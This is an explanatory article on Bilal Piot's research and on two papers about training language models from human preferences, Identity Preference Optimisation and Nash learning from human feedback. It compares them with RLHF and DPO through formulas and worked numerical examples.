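# Bilal Piot on learning from human preferences: IPO and Nash learning

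## Piot's earlier research and the standard way of learning from preferences

Bilal Piot is a machine-learning researcher who works on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to act by collecting rewards. Since 2023 he has co-written a series of papers on how to train language models on human preferences. In this training, people compare two answers to the same prompt, and the model becomes more likely to give the sort of answer they prefer. Developers usually begin by turning the comparisons into a numerical score for every answer.

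Two of Piot's papers challenge that step and offer replacements. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) introduced Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO), which learns directly from the comparisons. The other paper, led by Rémi Munos, proposed Nash learning from human feedback, which aims for a model whose answers are preferred at least half the time over those of any other model. Both were group efforts, with seven authors on the first paper and eighteen on the second.

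### From Metz to DeepMind

Piot did his doctorate between 2011 and 2014 on the Metz campus of Supélec, a French engineering school. Olivier Pietquin directed the thesis and Matthieu Geist co-directed it (Geist, *Contrôle optimal et apprentissage automatique, applications aux interactions homme-machine*, 2016). The thesis was about offline learning from expert demonstrations, in which a program must learn only from a fixed set of recordings of an expert at work. It shared second place in a French prize for AI theses, according to *AFIA Thesis Award 2015* (2015), a notice from CRIStAL, the computer science laboratory in Lille.

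Part of the work belonged to Ilhaire, a European project on laughter between people and animated characters. Geist explains that the group turned to demonstrations because nobody knows how to write a reward for laughing at the right moment, whereas an engineer can fairly easily write a sensible one for a booking system or a tutoring program. Developers of language models have much the same problem, since there is no formula for a good answer either.

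Piot moved from Metz to Lille, where *Score-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (El Asri, Piot and colleagues, 2016) lists him as a member of SequeL, the university's team for sequential learning. He then joined DeepMind. An affiliation note in *Is the Bellman residual a bad proxy?* (Geist, Piot and Pietquin, 2016), published at NeurIPS in 2017, lists him as "now with Google DeepMind, London". A 2017 journal article, *Bridging the Gap Between Imitation Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Piot, Geist and Pietquin), lists both employers. He was still at Google DeepMind when the IPO paper appeared in 2024.

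### Is it worth estimating a reward?

Ten years before the preference papers, Piot compared learning a reward with learning behaviour directly. In apprenticeship learning, a program learns to copy an expert's choices, much as a classifier learns to label photographs. In inverse reinforcement learning, it first works out a reward that would explain those choices, then searches for the behaviour that maximises that reward. In *Learning from Demonstrations* (2013), Piot, Geist and Pietquin investigated when the extra step is worthwhile.

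They began with theory. Suppose a classifier picks a different action from the expert's in a fraction ε of the situations the expert meets. Let γ be the discount factor, which sets how much future rewards count, and $R_{\max}$ the largest reward in absolute size. The value lost by following the classifier in place of the expert is then at most

$$\frac{2R_{\max}\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The corresponding bound for an algorithm that estimates a reward has the same term, plus a term for estimation error and a multiplying constant that may exceed one. This suggests that estimating a reward only adds sources of error, but the comparison is loose because the classifier's bound holds for any reward, including the expert's real one, while the other bound holds only for the reward that the algorithm has estimated. Both bounds are also weak at the discount factor of 0.99 that the group used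 in its experiments. At that value, the classifier's bound is 20,000 × $R_{\max}$ × ε, but the values of two policies can differ by at most 200 × $R_{\max}$, so the bound is informative only if the classifier errs less than 1% of the time.

The experiments gave a different answer. Piot and colleagues generated 100 random decision problems, each with 50 to 100 states and 5 to 10 actions, and computed an expert for each. They then drew demonstrations of between 50 and 500 steps, 100 sets per problem at each length, and gave them to a plain classifier and to two algorithms that estimate a reward. The outcome depended on the kind of reward the expert had been pursuing. When every combination of state and action carried its own random reward, the classifier came out ahead as the data grew. With rewards on only a few combinations, the classifier did somewhat worse and the reward-based methods better.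 When the reward depended on the state alone, the reward-based methods won. Piot and colleagues suggest, without proof, that rich rewards make each choice nearly self-contained, so a mistake does little harm, while sparse rewards make the path matter, and a classifier doesn't account for where its actions lead.

A second set of experiments tested 50 variants of each problem after the demonstrations. In each variant, an action could lead to the same states as before, but with different probabilities. A copied policy cannot adapt to the new probabilities, but a program that has learned a reward can plan again. At best, a copying method could match the expert's original policy, carried over unchanged. With the two simpler kinds of reward, the reward-based methods eventually did better than that. With rich rewards, copying still worked better.

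The group turned estimated rewards into behaviour with an exact planning algorithm that was given the full rules of each problem, which favours the reward-based side. This made the comparison cleaner, but it left out what is usually the hard part of the reward-based approach. Geist later called the answer simple but incomplete, saying that it depends on how much the dynamics matter, what data are available and how hard the planning problem is.

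### Other work before 2023

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Structured Classification* (2012), by Klein, Geist, Piot and colleagues, recovered a reward by training a classifier to give the expert's action the highest score. The classifier's learned weights defined the reward. *Boosted and Reward-regularized Classification for Apprenticeship Learning* (2014), by Piot, Geist and Pietquin, instead used the reward to shape the classifier's training. The method trained a classifier on the expert's choices and penalised it for the complexity of the reward that its scores implied, without a separate stage to estimate that reward.

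In *Score-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by El Asri and colleagues, an expert scores each complete recorded interaction, good or bad, and the algorithm fits a reward to the scores by a method close to least-squares regression. The paper points out that this lets a company score the logs of a system already in use, and the group applied the method to a spoken dialogue system. Of the early papers, this one is closest to how language-model developers now collect human feedback, although its raters scored interactions instead of choosing between pairs.

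Many reinforcement learning methods try to minimise the Bellman residual, the amount by which an estimate of future reward fails a consistency equation that the true optimum satisfies. Geist and colleagues compared this with maximising the average reward directly and found that the residual is generally a bad proxy. In its later survey of the field, *Bellman Residual Minimization for Control* (2026) states more exactly that the residual can mislead unless the training data contain situations in the same proportions as an optimal policy would encounter them. A reward model has a similar weakness, because its accuracy on its training data may not carry over to the answers a newly trained model produces.

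At DeepMind, Piot worked on using demonstrations in deep learning. His entry in dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists three such papers: Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations (DQfD), a robotics counterpart for tasks with sparse rewards (DDPGfD), and a 2018 paper on Atari games that introduced the agent Ape-X DQfD. All three combine a reward signal with examples of good behaviour, a pairing that Geist had described in 2016 as young and little studied.

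Piot's other work before 2023 covers many topics. He co-wrote papers on the Atari-playing agents Reactor, Rainbow, Never Give Up and Agent57, and on Noisy Networks, a way of making such agents try new actions. Other papers cover exploration (World Discovery Models, BYOL-Explore and, in 2023, RECODE), the image-learning method BYOL, and languages that emerge between artificial agents. From 2015 to 2018 he also worked with Julien Pérolat on games between several players, and this work included a 2017 paper on learning Nash equilibria from fixed data. The 2022 paper on an agent for the board game Stratego has 34 authors, including Pérolat as first author, Piot, Munos and Mark Rowland.

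Piot's earlier research is most firmly linked to the preference papers through his co-authors. The IPO paper's seven authors had all worked together on a 2023 paper about self-predictive learning, which appears in ML Anthology's list of conference publications, *Piot, Bilal*. Geist, Piot's former supervisor, co-wrote the Nash paper, and the IPO paper cites his earlier work on the penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point. Piot's experience with equilibria is also documented. The 2013 question resembles the one about language models, but this does not show that the first led to the second.

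### How the standard method works

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Azar and colleagues describe it in a notation that makes its assumptions easy to see. The policy, π, is the model being trained, and π(y|x) is the probability that it gives answer y to prompt x.

The first step is to collect comparisons. A sampling policy μ, which may be an earlier version of the model, produces two answers y and y′ to a prompt x, and a person picks the better one. People disagree, so each pair has a probability p\*(y ≻ y′|x) that a randomly chosen person prefers y. The data don't include this probability, only individual choices, each recorded as a prompt with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$.

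Next, developers train a reward model, which gives a single answer a single score r(x, y). To connect scores with comparisons they use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952:

$$p(y \succ y'|x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The sigmoid function σ turns any gap between two scores into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. If the first answer scores higher by log 4, or about 1.39, then $e^{-z}$ is one quarter and the probability is 1/(1 + 1/4), so 80% of people should prefer the first answer. Only gaps matter, so adding ten to every score for a prompt changes nothing. Chess ratings work the same way, which is why Azar and colleagues also call the reward an Elo score.

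Training chooses the scores that make the recorded verdicts most probable, by minimising

$$L(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

If human preferences follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the fitted probabilities approach the true ones as the data grow. But the formula is a strong assumption. Suppose 80% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and 80% prefer B to a third answer C. Each preference corresponds to a score gap of log 4, and the two gaps add up to log 16, so the model must predict that 94% prefer A to C, regardless of what people would choose between those two.

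In the last step the reward model takes the place of the human raters. The policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, commonly one called PPO, adjusts the policy to maximise

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Here πref is the reference policy, which is the model before this stage of training. The second term is the KL penalty, and τ sets its strength. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/πref(y|x)) over the new policy's own answers. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the new one concentrates on answers that the old one rarely gave. Without the penalty, training could move the model far from the fluent text it started with, towards answers that the reward model overrates.

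The two-answer example shows the balance. Let the reference policy give each answer half the time, let the better answer score log 4 and the other zero, and set τ to 1. Moving to an 80/20 split raises the average score by 0.42 and costs 0.19 in penalty, a clear gain. Giving the better answer every time raises the score by 0.69 and costs exactly 0.69, so the policy would be no better off than at the start. The best split is in fact 80/20, as a general formula for the optimum confirms:

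$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\tau\big).$$

The optimal policy multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows with the answer's score. In the example, doubling τ narrows the split to 67/33, and halving it widens the split to 94/6.

### Removing the reward model

Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues proposed in 2023, reads the formula for the optimum backwards. If the score determines the best policy, then the policy also reveals the score. Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another removes the unknown constant of proportionality, and taking logarithms gives

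$$r(x,y) - r(x,y') = \tau \log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi^*(y'|x)} - \tau \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'|x)}.$$

The score gap is thus τ times the amount by which the policy has shifted the odds between the two answers. The Bradley-Terry formula needs nothing except score gaps, so this expression can go straight into the reward model's loss, with the policy in training in place of the optimal one:

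$$\min_\pi\; -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\tau \log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi(y_l|x)} - \tau \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right].$$

Every quantity in this loss is a probability that a language model can compute for a given text. DPO needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It is an offline method because the policy learns from a fixed set of comparisons and does not have to generate text during training. In the running example, a policy with an 80/20 split has shifted the odds from 1:1 to 4:1, so the expression inside σ is log 4 and the implied preference is 80%, as it should be. Rafailov and colleagues proved that DPO and RLHF have the same optimum when the Bradley-Terry model fits the preferences perfectly and the reward model reaches the best possible fit. Azar and colleagues say that DPO performs competitively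 with RLHF on standard language tasks, with less computation and simpler code.

Like the classifier in the 2013 study, DPO learns behaviour from recorded choices without a separate reward. A learned reward helped in that study because actions had distant consequences and the rules could change. Azar and colleagues treat answering a prompt as a single decision with nothing after it, so the study's findings are not evidence for or against a reward model in their setting.

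They look for those grounds in two approximations that RLHF relies on. The first is that a score for each answer can replace preferences between pairs, which the Bradley-Terry formula assumes. The second is that a reward model fitted to answers from the sampling policy μ remains accurate on the different answers that the policy π produces as it improves. DPO avoids the second approximation by not using a reward model, but its loss is still the Bradley-Terry loss, so it depends on the first as heavily as RLHF does.

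## The mathematical case against relying on scores: the IPO paper

To analyse RLHF and DPO together, Azar and colleagues wrote a single objective that covers both and contains only preference probabilities, with no scores.

### One objective for both methods

They call it Ψ-preference optimisation (ΨPO):

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\Big[\Psi\big(p^*(y\succ y')\big)\Big]-\tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

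The policy π produces an answer y, and the sampling policy μ produces a competing answer y′. The formulas omit the prompt x because everything holds for each prompt separately. The function Ψ turns the probability that a random person prefers y to y′ into a value. Ψ can be any non-decreasing function, and its shape determines how much each extra percentage point of preference adds to that value.

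Suppose Ψ is the log-odds function, Ψ(q) = log(q/(1−q)), and the Bradley-Terry model holds. Ψ inverts the model's sigmoid, so Ψ(p\*(y ≻ y′)) equals r(y) − r(y′). Averaging over the alternative responses y′ leaves r(y) minus a constant. The constant does not affect which policy is best, so the objective is equivalent to that of RLHF, and DPO has the same optimum.

This form shows that RLHF can, oddly, count winning over one more person in 300 as much as winning over one more in ten. A rise in preference from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to the payoff, and so does a rise from 99% to 99.33%.

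### How the penalty can stop working

If everyone prefers y to y′, the Bradley-Terry formula fits only with an infinite score gap, because the log-odds of a 100% preference are infinite. The optimal policy depends on r/τ, so it gives y′ a probability of zero. Strengthening the KL penalty by raising τ doesn't keep the policy near the reference, because infinity divided by any finite number is still infinite.

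Preference data are often unanimous even when the population is not. If 80% of people prefer y and three people compare the pair, all three choose y with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, so about half the time the data show a preference of 100%. With one comparison per pair, the data always look unanimous. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that most datasets have a single rater or release only the combined verdict.

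Azar and colleagues think that RLHF avoids the problem because its reward model fits the data imperfectly. Developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its scores finite. Suppose training stops at a score gap of 3 for a pair on which all raters agree. If the starting policy gives both answers equally often, the best policy gives the better answer 95% of the time at τ = 1 and 73% at τ = 3, so the penalty still has an effect. DPO lacks this protection, although developers can still stop its training early.

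The argument assumes that training can set each answer's probability freely. A language model uses the same parameters for all its answers, so pushing the score gap between one pair of answers towards infinity disturbs other answers, which may keep the gap from growing that far. Azar and colleagues instead expect overfitting to get worse when there are very many possible prompts and answers and few comparisons for each. Mathematics alone does not settle which effect is larger.

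### Deriving the IPO loss

The remedy is to choose a Ψ that stays finite. Azar and colleagues take the simplest one, the identity Ψ(q) = q, which gives Identity Preference Optimisation its name. The policy now maximises its average chance of beating an answer from μ, minus the KL penalty. Writing p\*(y ≻ μ) for an answer's average win rate against μ, the optimum is

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(p^*(y\succ\mu)/\tau\big).$$

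IPO's solution is the RLHF solution with the win rate in place of the score. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so training can shift the odds between two answers by a factor of at most $e^{1/\tau}$.

Developers could estimate the win rates and then run reinforcement learning, but Azar and colleagues wanted to avoid both steps. They rearrange the formula for the optimum in the same way as DPO does. Let

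$$h_\pi(y,y')=\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi(y')}-\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')}$$

be the amount by which the policy has shifted the log-odds between the two answers. At the optimum, this equals the difference between their win rates divided by τ. Training can therefore minimise the squared difference between the two sides.

The data contain only single verdicts, not average win rates. Azar and colleagues therefore replace the difference in win rates with I, which is 1 if the person preferred y and 0 otherwise. The paper proves that, averaged over all pairs, the two losses differ only by a constant, even though the two quantities are not equal for any given pair, even on average over people. The proof requires both answers to be drawn independently from μ, which is not true of a dataset that always pairs one model's answer with another's.

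Each comparison enters the loss twice, once with the winner listed first and a target of 1/τ, and once with the loser first and a target of 0. Adding the two and completing the square gives

$$\tfrac12\Big[\big(h-\tfrac1\tau\big)^2+h^2\Big]=\Big(h-\tfrac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2+\text{constant},\qquad h=h_\pi(y_w,y_l).$$

The IPO loss is the average of $(h-1/(2\tau))^2$ over the dataset. It penalizes a gap $h$ between winner and loser that is above $1/(2\tau)$ as much as one that is below it by the same amount, whereas DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap widens.

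If πref and μ are both uniform over two answers and everyone prefers the first, DPO gives the first answer probability 1 for every τ. Under IPO, the first answer has a win rate of 3/4 against μ, because half the comparisons are with itself and count as ties. The second answer has a win rate of 1/4. The optimal probability of the first answer is therefore σ(0.5/τ), which is 0.62 at τ = 1 and 0.993 at τ = 0.1.

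The table applies the same formulas to a case where 80% of people prefer the first answer but a small sample happens to be unanimous. It gives the probability of the first answer at each method's optimum.

| Penalty strength | DPO, true 80% | DPO, unanimous sample | IPO, true 80% | IPO, unanimous sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 0.1 | over 99.9% | 100% | 95% | 99% |
| τ = 1 | 80% | 100% | 57% | 62% |
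| τ = 5 | 57% | 100% | 51% | 52% |

The unlucky sample changes DPO's result most when the penalty is strong, which is when a developer would least expect it. IPO's result hardly changes, but it is also nearly the same for an 80% majority as for a unanimous one.

### The simulations in the paper

Azar and colleagues also trained small policies on sampled verdicts. Their main example has three answers, a, b and c, and one verdict for each pair: a beats b, b beats c and a beats c. They ran 18,000 training steps from ten random seeds for several values of τ. DPO ended with all the probability on a at every τ. IPO kept the probability spread across the answers when the penalty was strong. At τ = 1, its loss on these data is lowest when a, b and c get 45%, 32% and 23% of the probability, and at τ = 0.1 it is lowest when a gets 96%.

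If an answer loses every comparison it appears in, DPO also drives its probability to zero, whatever the value of τ. Azar and colleagues expect this to be common in real data, where many answers appear only once. They illustrate it with another dataset, but the dataset as printed cannot produce this effect. In it, a beats b once, b beats a once, and c never appears. The DPO and IPO losses then depend only on the ratio between a and b, so both should leave a uniform policy unchanged, yet the paper reports that DPO moved away from it. Adding a comparison in which c loses would produce results like those reported.

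The paper concludes that these small experiments are enough to prove that IPO suits sampled preferences better than DPO does. The experiments do confirm the algebra when every answer has its own adjustable probability, but Azar and colleagues left tests on language models to future work.

### IPO still gives each answer a score

IPO does not assume the Bradley-Terry formula, but it still reduces each answer to one number, its average win rate against μ. The IPO paper notes that ordinary RLHF could optimise the same objective by using that number as the reward.

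Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) proved in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that with unlimited data, the best Bradley-Terry fit reproduces every answer's average win rate against μ, even if it gets individual pairs wrong. Under a Bradley-Terry model, a higher score always means a higher average win rate, so the fitted scores rank the answers exactly as IPO does.

Azar and colleagues prove that DPO and RLHF have the same optimum even when the Bradley-Terry model is wrong, as long as the best-fitting scores are finite. Given unlimited data, DPO, RLHF and IPO therefore favour answers in the same order relative to the reference policy, and differ only in how strongly they favour them. When preferences are close to even, a score gap is about four times the corresponding gap in win rates, so DPO acts roughly like IPO with a quarter of the τ.

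This contradicts the IPO paper's last example, which has four answers. Each row of the table shows how often people prefer that answer to the one in each column, and the last column gives the row's average.

| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | y₄ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 50% | 99% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| y₂ | 1% | 50% | 75% | 25% | 38% |
| y₃ | 75% | 25% | 50% | 25% | 44% |
| y₄ | 75% | 75% | 75% | 50% | 69% |

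Azar and colleagues report that at τ = 0.1 IPO picks y₄ while DPO picks y₁, and they attribute DPO's choice to y₁'s 99% win rate over y₂. But y₄ has the highest average win rate, so with a uniform sampling policy DPO should pick it too. At that τ, DPO's optimum gives y₄ a probability above 99.9%, and IPO's gives it 78%. Averaging the log-odds, as the ΨPO formula does, also puts y₄ ahead, by 0.82 to 0.60. The reported disagreement therefore does not follow from the printed table and is not good evidence that the two methods choose different answers.

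Differences in strength can still matter. Munos and colleagues give an example in which the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly and three answers score 0, log 9 and log 2. Suppose the policy must use the first answer twice as often as the second, as a strong penalty might roughly require. Mixing those two in that ratio gives an average score of 0.73, against 0.69 for always giving the third answer, but people prefer the third answer to the mixture 50.5% of the time. The mixture has the higher average because the second answer's score is very high, which counts for less when an answer can only win or lose a comparison.

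IPO also shares a weakness with reward models, because its scores depend on which other answers μ produces. Munos and colleagues prove that the best Bradley-Terry scores change with the sampling policy whenever preferences do not fit the formula, and IPO's win rates change with it by definition. In the four-answer table, if μ produces y₂ 70% of the time and each other answer 10% of the time, the average win rate of y₁ rises to 79% and that of y₄ to 73%. IPO and DPO then both favour y₁, although y₄ beats each of the other answers 75% of the time.

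### What a low loss does not guarantee

The IPO paper proves that its loss has only one minimum if μ can produce every answer that πref can. If μ never produces an answer, the loss does not constrain that answer's probability. An appendix gives an example in which μ produces only two of three possible answers. The loss fixes the ratio of those two answers' probabilities but not the probability of the third, so infinitely many policies reach the minimum.

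Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) showed how bad this can be in *The Importance of Online Data*. In their example, the reference policy never gives the third answer, and the comparisons are drawn from that policy, so the third answer never appears in the dataset. A policy can minimise the IPO loss and still put probability on that answer, which makes its KL divergence from the reference infinite. They prove a similar result for DPO. RLHF cannot drift in this way if its scores stay between −R and R, because its divergence is then at most 2R/τ. This supports the idea that finite scores protect RLHF, but RLHF also measures its penalty on the policy's own answers, whereas IPO and DPO use only those in the dataset.

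The proof shows that such a policy exists, not that training would find it. A language model also gives almost every text some tiny probability, so in practice the divergence would be very large rather than infinite. The problem does seem to matter in practice, at least for DPO. When Song and colleagues extended DPO with a KL penalty on the model's own answers, the divergence of a 1.4-billion-parameter summarisation model fell from 45 to 27, and its win rate, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 42% to 46%.

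IPO is also limited on pairs that the dataset does contain, because its target is a shift relative to the reference policy and the result therefore depends on the starting point. Chen and colleagues prove that if the reference policy favours the rejected answer by a log-ratio of more than 1/(2τ), a policy with zero IPO loss still gives the rejected answer the higher probability. At τ = 1, this happens when the rejected answer is more than 1.65 times as likely as the preferred one under the reference policy. At τ = 0.1, the threshold is 148 times. Such ratios can easily be large for whole texts, since every extra word lowers an answer's probability.

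A penalty for leaving the reference is partly meant to do this, so whether it counts as a failure depends on what one wants from training. DPO has no fixed target and could reverse any ranking, but it rarely does in practice. When Chen and colleagues trained the open language model Pythia 2.8B with DPO, fewer than 10% of the pairs that began in the wrong order had switched by the point of lowest validation loss. They suggest that IPO could instead set a separate target for each pair, based on how the reference policy ranks that pair.

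### IPO and DPO as members of one family

Six of the seven IPO authors, including Piot, later examined what these losses have in common in *Generalized Preference Optimization* (GPO; Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024). The paper treats learning from comparisons as a classification problem, in which the task is to predict which of two answers won. Every GPO loss has the form f(βρ), where f is a convex function, β sets the strength of regularisation, and ρ is the shift in log-odds towards the winner, written h above.

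| Method | Loss f(βρ) | When the shift ρ is already large |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | log(1 + exp(−βρ)) | keeps pushing it up, ever more weakly |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − βρ) | stops pushing |
| IPO | (βρ − 1)² | pushes it back down |

Zhao and colleagues proposed SLiC in 2023, and the table shows only the part of its loss that compares answers. For IPO, β equals 2τ. Standard classification theory offers other choices of f, such as the exponential loss, and each gives a new training method.

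At the start of training ρ is close to zero, and a smooth loss is approximately

$$f(0)+f'(0)\,\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\rho]+\tfrac12 f''(0)\,\beta^2\,\mathbb{E}[\rho^2].$$

The term in ρ moves the policy towards the winners, and the term in ρ² penalises any movement away from the reference. All smooth members of the family therefore behave like IPO at first, each with its own effective β. DPO's penalty is half as strong as IPO's at the same β. This agrees with the factor of four in τ, because IPO's β is twice its τ.

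Tang and colleagues show that the squared penalty and the KL penalty push the policy back towards the reference in the same way, but the KL penalty does so on the policy's own answers and the squared penalty on those in the dataset. They tracked both quantities while training summarisation models. With a large β the two rose together, and with a small β the connection weakened. Even where they rose together, the KL divergence ranged from about 0.3 to 30 while the squared penalty ranged from about 0.03 to 3. A policy can therefore drift only a little from the reference on the dataset's answers but much further on its own.

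Tang and colleagues then tested whether the choice of loss affects quality. They used an 11-billion-parameter preference model in place of human judges to compare each trained policy's summaries with those of a fixed baseline. They trained for 20,000 steps with each loss at many values of β, checking the results every 2,000 steps. For every loss, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. The peaks were about equally high and came at similar KL divergences. IPO's squared loss did best at a β of about 1 and most of the others at about 10, a difference in the direction that the theory predicts.

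A second comparison used Google's PaLM 2 to judge 2,000 summaries. All the losses did best with β between 0.1 and 1, and they performed about equally well, so the choice of β mattered more than the choice of loss. Tang and colleagues also say that, despite the overfitting argument, losses such as DPO's behave reasonably well in practice because real preferences are almost never deterministic. A pair with only one verdict still looks unanimous, so this defence presumably depends on the model averaging over many similar pairs with conflicting verdicts.

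## The mathematical case for a Nash equilibrium as the goal

Nash learning keeps all the pairwise preferences and looks for a policy that no rival can beat more than half the time. Unlike IPO, it does not give each answer a score, mainly because some preferences do not fit any set of scores.

### How consistent people can produce a cycle

Munos and colleagues give an example in which three people rate three answers. Only the order of each person's ratings matters.

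| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | y₃, y₁, y₂ |
| Person 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 | y₂, y₃, y₁ |
| Person 3 | 9 | 8 | 7 | y₁, y₂, y₃ |

Each person's ranking is consistent, but two of the three people prefer y₁ to y₂, two prefer y₂ to y₃, and two prefer y₃ to y₁. The group's preferences form a cycle in which each answer beats the next with probability 2/3. Voting theorists call this the Condorcet paradox. A reward model would have to score y₁ above y₂, y₂ above y₃, and y₃ above y₁, which is impossible. If the data cover the answers equally, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for every pair.

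Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that scores can reproduce the majority's choice on every pair if and only if there are no cycles and no ties. When they drew the shares of the six possible rankings of three answers at random, about 6% of the draws produced a cycle. As the number of answers grows, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast, even with only three raters.

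That theorem assumes that people's rankings are random draws from a model that limits how much more attractive one answer can be than another. But many real prompts have some answers that almost everyone rejects. A cycle may also involve only poor answers, and then it hardly affects which answer a model should give.

### The preference game

Write P(y ≻ y′) for the preference probability p\*(y ≻ y′), and P(π ≻ π′) for its average when π produces y and π′ produces y′. Two players each choose a policy. One receives P(π ≻ π′) and the other receives the remainder, 1 − P(π ≻ π′). The goal is the policy with the best worst case:

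$$\pi^*=\arg\max_\pi\min_{\pi'}P(\pi\succ\pi').$$

The rules treat both players alike, so each can guarantee a payoff of one half. If both play π\*, neither gains by switching, which makes it a Nash equilibrium. In the three-person example, π\* gives each answer a third of the time, and every possible reply then wins exactly half its comparisons. A policy that always gave y₁ would lose to y₃ two-thirds of the time. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Wang and colleagues were the first to study learning from preferences as a game of this kind. Munos and colleagues analysed a version with a KL penalty:

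$$P_\tau(\pi\succ\pi')=P(\pi\succ\pi')-\tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The game now penalizes each player for moving away from the reference policy and rewards the opponent by the same amount. This game has exactly one equilibrium. If there were two, the preference terms would cancel when comparing them, leaving only KL divergences between the two policies. These must be zero, so the policies are identical. The original game can have many equilibria. For example, if people are indifferent between all answers, every policy is an equilibrium.

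The penalty also weakens the guarantee. A rival policy that is further from the reference can beat the regularised equilibrium more than half the time, and its win rate can exceed 50% by up to τ times the difference in KL divergence. At τ = 0.008, a rival whose divergence is 10 units larger could win up to 58% of comparisons.

### A divided population

Munos and colleagues also argue that the equilibrium reflects a divided population better than a reward model does. Their example has three types of people, each with a firm preference on one pair of responses and no preference on the other pairs. Type 1 prefers y₂ to y₁, type 2 prefers y₁ to y₃, and type 3 prefers y₃ to y₂. Type 1 makes up 1/3 − ε of the population, and the other two types make up 1/3 + ε/2 each.

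At ε = 0.03, y₂ beats y₁ 65% of the time, while y₁ beats y₃ and y₃ beats y₂ 67% of the time each. If the comparisons cover all answers equally, the average win rates are 50.75% for y₁, 50% for y₃ and 49.25% for y₂. The reward model therefore scores y₁ highest, and a policy that only maximises the score always gives y₁. The equilibrium policy gives y₁ and y₂ with probability 0.348 each and y₃ with probability 0.303. It gives y₂ often, despite its lowest score, because y₂ is the only answer that beats y₁. If ε were slightly negative, the score-maximising policy would switch entirely to y₂, while the equilibrium would barely change.

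This comparison is unfair to RLHF, which normally has a KL penalty that also spreads probability across the answers. In the table below, both methods have the same penalty and a reference policy that is uniform over the three answers. Each cell lists the probabilities of y₁, y₂ and y₃.

| Penalty strength | RLHF optimum | Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| τ = 1 | 34%, 32%, 33% | 34%, 33%, 33% |
| τ = 0.1 | 44%, 24%, 32% | 35%, 33%, 32% |
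| τ = 0.01 | 95%, under 1%, 5% | 35%, 35%, 30% |
| No penalty | 100%, 0%, 0% | 35%, 35%, 30% |

The contrast that Munos and colleagues describe appears only when the penalty is weak. With a stronger penalty, RLHF also keeps using all three answers, and its policy changes gradually as ε passes zero.

### Why the sampled answers matter less

The sampling policy alone can determine which answer in a cycle scores highest. In the three-person example, suppose it produces y₂ 80% of the time and each other answer 10% of the time. Then y₁, which beats y₂, has an average win rate of 62%, and y₃ has 38%. If y₃ had the 80% share instead, y₂ would score highest.

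A preference model takes both answers as input, so it does not have to give each answer a single score that fits many comparisons. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, the best prediction for a pair is the share of people who prefer one answer to the other, however often the pair appears. In the four-answer table from the IPO paper, the unpenalised equilibrium is therefore always y₄, even with the skewed sampling that makes IPO and DPO favour y₁.

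Munos and colleagues expect this independence to help when data is collected in several rounds, because developers can extend an existing preference model but would have to refit a reward model. They acknowledge that the independence is only an ideal. With limited data, a preference model is also less accurate on pairs unlike those in its training set.

### One step of Nash-MD

To find the regularised equilibrium, Munos and colleagues propose Nash-MD, a form of mirror descent, which here means multiplying each answer's probability by a factor and rescaling. Each step begins with a geometric mixture of the current policy $\pi_t$ and the reference policy:

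$$\tilde\pi_t(y)\propto\pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\tau}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\eta\tau},$$

where η is the learning rate. The algorithm then raises the probability of answers that do well against this mixture:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\propto\tilde\pi_t(y)\exp\big(\eta P(y\succ\tilde\pi_t)\big).$$

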